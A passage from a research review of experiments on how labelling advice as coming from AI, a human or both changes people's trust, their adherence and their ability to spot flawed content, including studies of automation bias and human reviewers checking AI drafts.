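Some of the conflict disappears once we separate the two comparisons. In the table, "no difference" means no significant difference.

| Study | Outcome | Hybrid compared with AI | Hybrid compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues (2024) | Rated reliability | No difference | Lower |
| Guo and Chen | Credibility and persuasion | No difference | Lower |
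| Reis and colleagues (2025) | Ratings of a doctor | Not compared | Lower |
| Swain and colleagues | Trust and intentions | Higher | Not compared |
| Yang and colleagues | Investment decisions | Higher | No difference |
| Himmelstein and Budescu | Revised forecasts | No difference | No difference |
| Cillo and colleagues | Use of advice | No higher | No higher |

On these outcomes, hybrid advice never did better than human advice or worse than AI advice. Researchers can therefore correctly report that a hybrid label raises trust if they compare it with an AI label, or lowers trust if they compare it with a human one. Swain and colleagues cite an experiment by Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024) in which people trusted a doctor most, a doctor working with AI less, and AI alone least. This ordering is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers add together the strengths of both sources, because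 they should then have trusted the hybrid most.

Something about the studies other than the choice of comparison must explain why adding a human improved on AI alone in the skin cancer and bank experiments but not in the chatbot experiments.

Participants in the skin cancer experiment saw results both with and without a dermatologist, which made the dermatologist's absence easy to notice. Swain and colleagues point out that the order was random, so any effect of comparing the two should not consistently favour either one. Random order keeps either label from gaining an overall advantage by coming first, but people could still infer that supervised results must be better because the app offers both kinds. Analysing only the first result each person saw would avoid this problem.

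Seeing both labels can't be the whole explanation, because the bank's customers each saw only one label and still favoured the hybrid. Seeing both also doesn't always change a label's effect. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice whether they saw the two together or separately.

A label may affect people less when they can compare the advice with a figure of their own, but this doesn't always remove the effect. The label made no difference to how people revised geopolitical forecasts, where they had such a figure. A patient reading about reflux disease has none and may rely more on the source. But the bank's customers also made their own risk assessments before receiving advice, and the label still affected them. Logg and colleagues also found clear effects of source labels on numerical estimates.

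People often report preferences that they don't act on. Cillo and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Logg and Schlund that uses the difference between hypothetical and real judgements to explain why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation. The same difference would explain why people prefer hybrid forecasts but use them no more than other forecasts. It doesn't explain the result at the bank, where the label changed decisions that could earn customers money.

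The forecasting experiments also involved real choices, since people gave up part of a possible bonus to see hybrid advice. It is more useful to distinguish between choosing an adviser and using the advice, as Harvey and De Baets did for single-source labels. A hybrid label can attract people to a service, as the forecasting results suggest, without affecting how they use each piece of advice.

The explanation that fits more of the results than the others is that some labels described an identifiable expert and others an abstract system. The bank's customers read that their adviser was a manager at their own bank, who always made the final recommendation. Swain and colleagues described a dermatologist who supervised a dermatology tool. By contrast, "human-involved AI" and "human-in-the-loop system" don't specify who the human is or what that person does, and the check by Guo and Chen suggests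 that readers treated such a system as little different from an AI.

The main exception is the chatbot study by Reis and colleagues. Its hybrid label said that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the answers, but it did no better than the AI label. Swain and colleagues suggest that the AI's purpose was unclear in that study. They contrast it with an experiment by Soellner and Koenigstorfer, which presented AI positively, as a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. In that experiment, adding a doctor increased people's willingness to comply. People may accept a machine that classifies photographs or predicts loan repayments, as long as a human is responsible for the result, but dislike one that talks to patients in place of a doctor.

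None of these experiments tested that idea directly. A suitable test would keep the advice constant while varying whether the label names a particular expert or only "human involvement", and whether the AI analyses data or writes the answer. It would also need "AI" and "human" labels for comparison. Until someone runs such a test, a company can't assume that the gain seen with a dermatologist or a bank manager will carry over to a chatbot with a human reviewer.

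### More adherence and better decisions

The hybrid label raised adherence to the advice in the skin cancer and bank experiments, but neither result shows that people evaluated the advice better. The moles in the skin cancer experiment were imaginary, so no assessment of them could be right or wrong. The main result in the bank experiment came from four loans for which all the advice was right.

In the skin cancer results, more people said they would leave a low-risk mole alone with a dermatologist's supervision. If the mole is harmless, this saves an unnecessary appointment. Swain and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a real app whose users made about twice as many insurance claims for harmless skin conditions after a low-risk result, which suggests that the app alone had not reassured them.

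The same reassurance is dangerous for someone with a melanoma that the app has missed. If 100 people received a wrong low-risk result and responded as the participants did, about 45 would leave the mole alone under the AI label and 57 under the hybrid label. The dermatologist would have to correct about a fifth of the app's missed cancers to offset the extra reassurance. A dermatologist who examines every photograph closely may correct far more than that, but one who approves results in bulk may not, even though the label would reassure people just as much.

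The bank's customers show a similar difference between following advice and profiting from it. Yang and colleagues report that the hybrid label raised payoffs by about 45% compared with the AI label, but this doesn't mean that customers ended up with 45% more money. The figure was calculated from the logarithm of each payoff, a scale on which keeping €100 instead of losing all of it counts for far more than doubling it. Like the effect on agreement, it also depends on the four loans where the advice was right. Two of those loans ended in default, and customers who followed the advice on them avoided losing everything they would have invested.

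Three of the ten loan recommendations were wrong under every label. On one loan, for example, every adviser recommended against investing, but the borrower repaid in full, and €100 invested would have grown to €231. Across all customers, the average potential payoff per loan fell from €115 with their initial decisions to €111 after they received advice.

The online experiment could have shown whether the hybrid label made people less likely to spot such mistakes, because both groups saw the same ten recommendations, three of them wrong. Yang and colleagues report the label's effect separately for riskier and safer loans, but not for right and wrong advice. The 7.1-point increase could therefore mean that people followed more of the right advice, more of the wrong advice, or both.

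## Whether a label helps people notice wrong advice

Unlike Yang and colleagues, some researchers have reported how a label affects responses separately for sound content and for false or flawed content. They found little evidence that an "AI" label makes readers more wary. In the most detailed experiment, an "AI" label made no clear difference, and naming a human author made people much worse at recognising bad reasoning.

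### Bad reasoning in online comments

Nahar and colleagues had 505 American adults judge comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional or drawing a general conclusion from a few cases. Readers can detect a fallacy without knowing anything about the subject, so this experiment avoids errors that participants have no means of finding.

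Each person rated 32 comments for logical accuracy on a five-point scale. For each person, all the comments carried the same label ("human", "human with AI assistance", "AI with human assistance" or "AI") or no label. The researchers avoided politically heated topics. They also rotated the comments, so that the same story appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a flawed one for others. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only the label "human with AI assistance" was true.

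| Label | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The labels made no significant difference to ratings of sound comments, but flawed comments scored almost a full point higher under "human" and "human with AI assistance" than with no label. These two labels therefore made people worse at telling sound comments from flawed ones, shrinking the gap between their ratings by about two thirds. If the labels had only made people more generous, ratings of sound comments should have risen too, and they had room to rise because they averaged less than 4 out of 5. Nahar and colleagues also got the same result from a statistical model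 that treats the ratings as ordered categories, so the limits of the scale are unlikely to have produced it.

None of the labels helped people notice wrong advice more than leaving it unlabelled did. Ratings of flawed comments labelled "AI" or "AI with human assistance" did not differ significantly from those in the unlabelled group. Without that group, the study would have shown only that the gap was three times as large under "AI" as under "human", which might have suggested that the "AI" label makes readers vigilant.

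The label "AI with human assistance" is the closest to "AI, reviewed by a doctor". Flawed comments scored 2.59 under this label and 2.53 under "AI", a difference well within chance. This gives no clear evidence that mentioning a human led readers to leave the checking to somebody else, which should have raised the score. However, "assistance" implies less than a review by a doctor, and many readers did not remember the label. Only 67% of this group could identify it afterwards, compared with 86% to 88% under the other three labels, and some remembered it as "human with AI assistance". The ratings of flawed comments barely changed when the analysis included only the 415 people who identified their label correctly.

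### Why the human labels did harm

Nahar and colleagues think the human labels encouraged people to judge by the source instead of the argument. Participants who saw those labels took 25 minutes on average, about three minutes less than the others. The shorter time fits this explanation, but it could also be a result of missing the fallacies, since people who don't notice a flaw have less to think about. The averages also combine time spent on sound and flawed comments.

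Participants' descriptions of how the comments were written help explain why the two hybrid labels had such different effects. Under "human with AI assistance", people usually imagined a person with an opinion who had used AI to tidy the prose. One described "human opinions that have been lightly polished". Under "AI with human assistance", they imagined an AI author and a human who checked or guided it. Participants seem to have responded to whoever they thought had supplied the ideas.

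Not everyone believed the label. Some people who saw "human" suspected AI because the comments seemed too polished or generic, while some who saw "AI" suspected a human because of typos and emotional language. The check at the end only required people to identify the label they had seen, so those who doubted it could still answer correctly. If doubters discounted the label, its effect on people who believed it would be larger than the average effect.

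Some participants also took illogical reasoning as a sign that a human had written a comment, so they might have excused fallacies under the "human" label because they expected people to argue loosely. But sound comments didn't score higher under that label, as they should have if participants were applying a lower standard to human writers.

People's confidence in their ratings was little guide to whether a comment was flawed. The unlabelled group was slightly less confident about flawed comments (3.82) than sound ones (3.93), and the labelled groups showed no significant difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that labels may inflate confidence, but the difference between groups was not itself significant.

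When the 505 participants ranked the five conditions by preference, 348 put "human" first and 461 put "no source disclosure" last. Participants therefore most disliked the condition in which readers had best distinguished sound comments from flawed ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that removing labels is not a viable solution. The ranking may exaggerate the dislike, because "no source disclosure" sounds like a refusal to name the source when it is listed beside four options that do, and participants described it as suspicious. Someone who reads an ordinary unlabelled comment may never think about the missing source.

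The size of these effects is a reason for caution. Judging by the reported standard errors, trust in the commenter was about 0.85 standard deviations higher under the "human" label than under "AI", around three times the gap that Reis and colleagues found between "doctor" and "AI". Participants in the fallacy experiment saw the same label for 32 comments in a row, far more exposure than a patient gets from one paragraph. They had also read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half the comments contained one, which presumably made them more alert than usual. They rated arguments but did not act on advice. A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion, so a person who misses the fallacy won't necessarily make a bad decision.

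### Language models on the same comments

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three older language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). No label significantly changed how any of them rated sound or flawed comments. The results were much the same when the researchers told the models to reason step by step or act as experts in logic, and when they tested two smaller models.

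The models were steady, but they distinguished sound comments from flawed ones less well than people who saw no label. The gap between ratings of sound and flawed comments was 1.47 for these people, between 1.17 and 1.34 for Gemini, depending on the label, and no more than 0.80 for the other two models. For people who saw the "human" label, the gap was 0.42, smaller than for any model under any label. These comparisons are loose, because one rater may use more of the scale than another.

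People and models also missed different fallacies. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, where a writer presents two options as the only ones. The models were most lenient towards arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. A model could therefore catch some errors that a human reader would miss. Labels might still affect models in other tasks, though, since Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels influenced models' judgements of trust.

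### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

Readers usually can't find a medical error by following the argument. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged 56% of the AI's answers to be highly accurate. The journal *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

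In the third experiment, 100 people each read ten answers drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate AI answers. Each person first read that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a "doctor assisted by AI", regardless of who had written them.

| AI's answers | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: trust (out of 5) | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
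| Less accurate: trust (out of 5) | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Accurate: rated as valid | 96.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Less accurate: rated as valid | 85.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |

The labels had little effect overall. The "doctor" label significantly increased trust in accurate AI answers compared with the other two labels, but had no detectable effect on trust in less accurate ones. It made no significant difference to whether people thought an answer was valid, would follow it or would look for more information.

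Shekar and colleagues interpret the trust ratings as showing that a desirable source adds to trust only when the answer is good. If so, the label would help people distinguish good answers from bad ones, but they tested its effect separately for accurate and less accurate answers and did not compare the two effects directly. The gap in trust between accurate and less accurate answers was 0.29 points larger with the "doctor" label than with the "AI" label. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.60 for this difference, which just includes zero.

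The validity judgements are even less informative. Under the "doctor" label, the share of answers rated valid was 10.2 percentage points higher for accurate answers than for less accurate ones. Under "AI", the gap was 7.2 points. Each of the underlying percentages is based on only about 110 judgements. Even ignoring that each person made several judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps runs from about 7 points in favour of "AI" to 13 in favour of "doctor". The experiment therefore can't rule out either a useful improvement or a harmful loss in people's ability to tell accurate answers from less accurate ones.

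The trust result may also have arisen by chance. Shekar and colleagues asked eight questions about three kinds of answer, which makes 24 tests of the labels. Two were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected even if labels had no effect.

In the same study's previous experiment, 96 other people answered the same questions without seeing any labels. They rated 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the less accurate ones as valid, much like the people who saw labels. People in both experiments accepted most of the less accurate answers, so there was plenty of room for a label to help them tell the two kinds apart.

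### When doctors know that an answer came from AI

Shekar and colleagues also compared ratings from doctors who knew the source of each answer with ratings from doctors who didn't. Three doctors rated each answer, which gave a score between 3 and 9.

| | Source known: doctors' answers | Source known: AI's answers | Source hidden: doctors' answers | Source hidden: AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
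| Accuracy | 8.12 | 7.00 | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Completeness | 7.29 | 6.29 | 7.43 | 7.23 |

The AI's answers scored about as well as the doctors' when raters didn't know the source, but about a point lower when they did. Shekar and colleagues call this a bias against AI. Different doctors rated the answers in each condition, but both groups gave the human answers almost identical scores, so the informed group is unlikely to have simply been stricter.

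Knowing that AI had written an answer clearly made doctors rate it less favourably. This may have been bias, or they may have read the answer more closely and found real errors that doctors who didn't know the source missed. We can't tell which without an independent record of the errors, and the doctors' own ratings were the only standard of accuracy.

This also affects the experiment on lay readers, because the doctors who sorted the AI's answers into accurate and less accurate knew that an AI had written them. An answer could also count as less accurate because most of the doctors rated it "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended on the situation. If knowing the source made the doctors too harsh, some of the "less accurate" answers were acceptable, and the people who trusted those answers made no mistake.

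### True and false news

A label can also identify who recommended a story rather than who wrote it. *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans* (Ma, Huang and Dennis, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on social media news. Labelling stories as recommended by AI reduced belief in true stories and had no material effect on belief in false ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. Labelling them as recommended by an expert increased belief in true stories without affecting belief in false ones, which is the clearest case here of a label helping people tell true from false.

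*Artificial Intelligence Recommendations Amplify the Sharing of True and Fake News* (Ma, Dennis and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports three American experiments on a different outcome, what people share. In the first, labelling a story as recommended by an AI agent made people more likely to share it, whether it was true or false, and labelling it as recommended by a human expert had a similar effect. AI labels again increased the sharing of false stories in the second experiment, which presented the AI as a more machine-like algorithm, and in the third, which repeated the test after generative AI had become common.

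An increase in sharing of both kinds of story is a change in response bias, and the opposite of what policymakers want from a warning. The labels might also have changed discrimination, if sharing rose more for one kind than the other. Dennis explains the reasoning behind the experiments in Ivy College of Business' *Why AI labels might make fake news worse*. Politicians in the European Union and China hoped people would treat an AI label as a red flag and check the story, but people might equally "see AI as a seal of approval".

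The researchers attribute the increase to fast, intuitive thinking replacing slower deliberation. A recommendation may also encourage sharing more simply, by leading people to expect that others will find a story interesting, which they can do without believing the story or considering whether it is true.

The two papers report conflicting results for true stories. An AI recommendation reduced engagement, which included sharing, in the earlier experiments but increased sharing in the later ones. The difference between belief and sharing can't fully explain this conflict. In the earlier experiments, people engaged more with stories they believed, but an AI recommendation weakened this link and left agreement with their existing views as the main influence on engagement. The effect on sharing may therefore depend on which stories the researchers chose and who read them.

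An experiment on AI-written posts also found that a label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, Lin and Zhang had participants rate eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. GPT-4 had written the posts from an official list of debunked rumours, with four repeating a rumour and four correcting one. Participants found the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible when a red notice accurately disclosed the AI's involvement.

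### Wrong advice to doctors

Unlike most participants in label experiments, doctors are trained to find the errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. Each doctor saw six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI" and the rest that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a track record on a par with experts.

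The 138 radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The drop was similar for right and wrong advice, so the label lowered their ratings without changing how well those ratings separated the two. The ratings of the other 127 doctors, who worked in internal or emergency medicine, did not differ significantly between labels.

The doctors' diagnoses are better evidence of whether they caught errors than their opinions of the advice. Gaube and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on response bias or discrimination in either group of doctors. Radiologists said they thought less of advice labelled as coming from an AI, but they used it the same way as advice labelled as coming from a radiologist.

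Each doctor received only two wrong diagnoses as advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result closest to significance was a difference in the non-radiologists' overall accuracy between labels (p = 0.08). There was room for a label to help, since radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice and the other doctors about 62%. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both.

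Wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays with problems in places that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart. Gaube and colleagues suggest that reading a diagnosis first may have led doctors to look for evidence that supported it. Doctors usually get a colleague's opinion after they have done an initial review themselves. Changing the label won't solve the problem if the cause is that doctors read the advice first.

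The experiment took place before chatbots were common, and doctors' expectations of AI have probably changed since. The 2023 follow-up by Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice, so it did not repeat this test.

### Where labels have their effect

| Study | Label | Sound content | Flawed content | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Human, or human with AI assistance | No difference | Rated more logical | Discrimination fell |
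| Nahar and colleagues | AI, or AI with human assistance | No difference | No difference | Neither |
| Shekar and colleagues, lay readers | Doctor | Trusted more | No difference | Neither, or possibly better discrimination |
| Ma and colleagues (2024) | AI | Believed less | No difference | Discrimination fell |
| Ma and colleagues (2024) | Expert | Believed more | No difference | Discrimination rose |
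| Ma and colleagues (2025) | AI or expert | Shared more | Shared more | Response bias |
| Lin and Zhang | AI | Less credible | More credible | Discrimination fell |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists' ratings | AI | Rated lower | Rated lower | Response bias |
| Gaube and colleagues, diagnoses | AI | No difference | No difference | Neither |

An "AI" label did not help people tell sound content from flawed content in any of these experiments. The effect of a human label is harder to explain. In the fallacy experiment, a human label raised ratings of flawed content only, whereas the expert label on news, and perhaps the "doctor" label on medical answers, raised ratings of sound content only.

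One explanation for both results is that people turn to the label when the content leaves them unsure. A reader who can follow a sound argument has little need to know who wrote it, but a fallacy is harder to judge. Even expert annotators often disagreed about the comments in this collection, so a reader with a vague doubt may settle it by looking at the author. With news, the true stories may be the harder ones to judge. They are often impossible to check on the spot, so an expert's recommendation helps, while a false story may be too implausible for any recommendation to make people believe it.

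The "human" label may have done the most damage with hasty generalisations, which people rated relatively highly but with relatively low confidence. A label may also be most dangerous on advice that is wrong but plausible, which is the kind a patient is likely to face when reading a fluent paragraph about acid reflux. Nobody has tested either idea directly.

The explanation doesn't account for the different effects of similar hybrid labels. "Human with AI assistance" had much the same effect as "human" in the fallacy experiment, but people trusted accurate medical answers labelled "doctor assisted by AI" no more than those labelled "AI". Readers expect only an opinion from an anonymous commenter, and a commenter who uses AI still supplies it. Patients expect knowledge from a doctor, and may wonder whether a doctor who needs an AI's help has enough of it.

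## What changes when the user shares the decision with an algorithm

A doctor who revises an AI's draft knows the final answer is partly their work. This could make the doctor check the draft more, because any mistake will be theirs, or less, because the software has already done most of the job. Researchers need to vary the person's role in the decision, as well as the source of the advice, to find out which.

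### More willing to use an algorithm, slightly less accurate with it

Sele and Chugunova compared people who could change the estimates they received with people who could not. The 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American pupils' maths scores. Before each block of five pupils, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They learned that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the two estimates for a pupil never differed by more than 2 percentiles. For 108 participants, the chosen source's estimate automatically became their prediction. The other 184 found it already filled in and could submit it or change it.

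People who had to accept the estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points (p = 0.01). Each person made four of the 1,168 choices, but the p-value is about what we would get by treating all the choices as independent, so the increase may be less certain than it looks.

People who could adjust the algorithm's estimate were less accurate than those who had to accept it, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 (p = 0.04). Yet they were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

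Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving what they were shown. The average change across all estimates, including those left alone, was 6.9 percentiles. Together, the changes raised the average error by about 0.6 percentiles. Roughly 54% of the total movement must therefore have been away from the pupils' true ranks and 46% towards them, which is close to what guesswork would produce.

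Uptake can rise while accuracy falls because the two depend on different decisions. People chose a source before seeing its estimates, and they were more likely to choose the model when they could make the final decision. Accuracy depended on how they then used the estimates. Because the two sources were equally good, choosing the model more often could not improve the predictions, but poor adjustments could make them worse.

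People adjusted the model's estimates as often as the other person's, but their adjustments to the model's estimates were about 0.9 percentiles smaller. The effect is small, since a typical adjustment was around 11 percentiles. Sele and Chugunova interpret the smaller adjustments as automation bias. Predictions based on the model's estimates were not significantly less accurate than those based on a person's.

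The study's most troubling result is that people adjusted the worst estimates less than the others. They changed 60% of the estimates in the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did change them, they made smaller changes (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). If a human is in the loop to stop serious errors, these people failed to do that.

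But participants may have had no way to succeed, because they saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used, such as family background and favourite subject. If a pupil with an unpromising profile did brilliantly, nothing on the screen would have shown it. Everyone also judged the same 20 pupils, so the result rests on about five of them. It is therefore weak evidence that a doctor, who can recognise a wrong dose, would miss one. It does show that giving people the right to intervene doesn't by itself lead them to intervene where they are needed.

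### Why willingness is not oversight

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) used a forecasting task to test how much control people need before they will use an imperfect model. Participants learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between its forecasts and their own. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

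The second study, of 816 people, varied the limit.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can barely reduce an error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care much less about how much they have. This is useful to a company that wants its staff to adopt a forecasting tool, but it isn't evidence that the staff will catch the tool's mistakes. People in the 2-percentile group were willing to use the model even though they could barely correct it.

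Control improved accuracy in these two studies because the alternative, people's own judgement, was worse. In a third study, people who relied on their own judgement in the final round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. As a rough illustration, we can apply these errors to the choices in the table. If 47% use the model unchanged and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is about 21.5. If 71% use the model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, it falls to about 19.8. Nearly all of that gain comes from people giving up their own forecasts. Sele and Chugunova offered no inferior alternative, so their participants' adjustments reduced accuracy without this offsetting gain.

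People in the third study chose their own method for the final round, so differences between people who used different methods may partly reflect the kinds of people who chose each one. The first round is better evidence because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned the methods. In that round, people who had to use the model unchanged were significantly more accurate than people who could adjust it freely.

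A limit on adjustments restricts helpful corrections as well as harmful ones. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can help when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient takes a blood thinner must be able to reject the algorithm's draft, and a system designed mainly to win the doctor's acceptance might not allow that.

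### Checking after someone else has checked

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether sharing a task makes people check less. In the study, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, for comparison. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with its findings marked in red, and were asked to find anything it had missed. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board each person examined.

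The robot marked every defect in the first three of four blocks, then missed five in the last. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, search time was a poor measure of their scrutiny.

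The evidence is only suggestive. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The groups also had different experience by the time the robot failed. People working alone had been finding defects throughout, while the others had searched 240 pictures in which the robot had already marked every defect. Those working with the robot may have lost practice, or reasonably stopped expecting to find unmarked defects, without feeling any less responsible. A doctor who reviews drafts from a very reliable AI is in the same position, and might miss its errors whichever explanation is right.

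The problem also occurs when people share a task with another person. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. This can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a 2018 paper by Cymek, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system cross-checked it less and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even the team's combined results were no better than one person's.

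For example, suppose a reviewer working alone finds 90% of failures. Two such reviewers would together find 99% if they kept up their effort and missed failures independently. But if each made less effort and found 25% fewer, each would find 67.5%, and together they would find about 89%. The organisation would have paid for a second reviewer without finding more failures, though it could truthfully advertise that two people had checked the result.

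### Sharing the blame

People may also leave bad advice uncorrected because it protects them. In *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023), 143 managers from German-speaking countries forecast sales of walking aids for a fictional company. Each received advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Both advisers gave the same poor forecast, based on a method unsuited to sales with a growth trend. The managers could see how the adviser's forecasts had compared with actual sales over the previous five years, so they had some chance of recognising the problem.

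Managers had to write a justification if their final forecast was off by more than 10%, but in half the conditions they were excused if they had left the adviser's forecast unchanged. In those conditions, they could avoid blame by accepting a forecast they had reason to doubt.

| Adviser | Could agreeing avoid the justification? | Average change to the forecast | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
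| Human expert | No | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| AI | No | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| AI | Yes | 6.0% | 17.0% |

Managers corrected the human expert about half as much when agreeing would protect them, and their forecasts became slightly worse. They did not do the same with the AI. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to be more willing to accept a human expert than software as a scapegoat. Managers rated the two advisers as equally competent and trusted them about equally, so a general dislike of AI is a less likely explanation.

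The statistical support is weak. The effect of the excuse differed between the human and AI advisers with a p-value of 0.059, and the increase in error with the human adviser had a p-value of 0.09 in a one-sided test. Comprehension questions also eliminated 82 of the original 225 managers. This left 23 and 33 people in the groups that could avoid the justification, compared with 43 and 44 in the others, so the questions may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

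The proposed explanation is also incomplete. Managers felt less responsible when they could avoid the justification, whether the adviser was human or an AI, but they reduced their corrections only when the adviser was human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI than when they work with a colleague, but the managers' ratings of responsibility did not show that difference. The explanation depends on what managers thought their superiors would accept, and Aschauer and colleagues did not ask them about this.

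Sele and Chugunova found that people made slightly smaller corrections to an algorithm than to a person, whereas the managers made larger corrections to the AI when they could avoid blame. Participants in the maths experiment were paid for accuracy and answered to nobody, so they didn't need an adviser to blame. A workplace could easily create the managers' situation by accident. If a hospital requires doctors to explain why they overrode a system but never why they agreed with it, agreeing becomes safer for the doctor, even when overriding the system would be safer for the patient.

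### Mandatory checkpoints

Designers often try to guarantee oversight by stopping the process until a person approves the result. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built such a system, CoSLR, for systematic literature reviews. In these reviews, researchers collect and summarise the studies on a question by a documented method. CoSLR's AI agents draft the search terms, the analysis and the report. A researcher has to approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report before the work can continue.

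After using the system for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a high rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low rating. Users can therefore place considerable trust in unchecked output even when a system has mandatory checkpoints. Islam and colleagues note that users can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so the system can record approval of text that nobody has verified.

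The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether or how the checkpoints affected trust. It also didn't measure whether people checked anything. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the mandatory ones, so they could have given a high rating and still reviewed the output carefully. The study didn't assess the quality of that output, so some of this trust may have been justified. Most participants (69.8%) said they would prefer more options for manual intervention.

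Real systems can make approval just as easy. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The paper's simulated version had one button to validate the system's assessment and another to modify it, and users never recorded an independent judgement. People who use the real system agree with it 96.8% of the time, although fewer than one in five of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct.

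A careful reviewer would also agree with nearly all the assessments if most were "low risk" and correct, so the high agreement is weak evidence of automatic approval. There is better evidence that seeing an answer first keeps people close to it. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing it. Staying close to the model helped them because it was more accurate than they were, but it would do harm when the model was badly wrong.

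### When accountability increases checking

Being answerable for a decision can make people check more if they expect somebody to look at their own part in it. The clearest evidence comes from another group in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, who also shared the monitoring with somebody else but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so having two people became an advantage. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

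This suggests the number of reviewers matters less than whether each one's work is visible. A label such as "reviewed by our medical team" doesn't identify anyone, and the system behind it may not either. An organisation could record what each reviewer approved, occasionally insert drafts with known errors, and tell each reviewer how many they caught. These experiments didn't test that arrangement, but it would recreate the expectation of individual feedback that seems to have made the difference.

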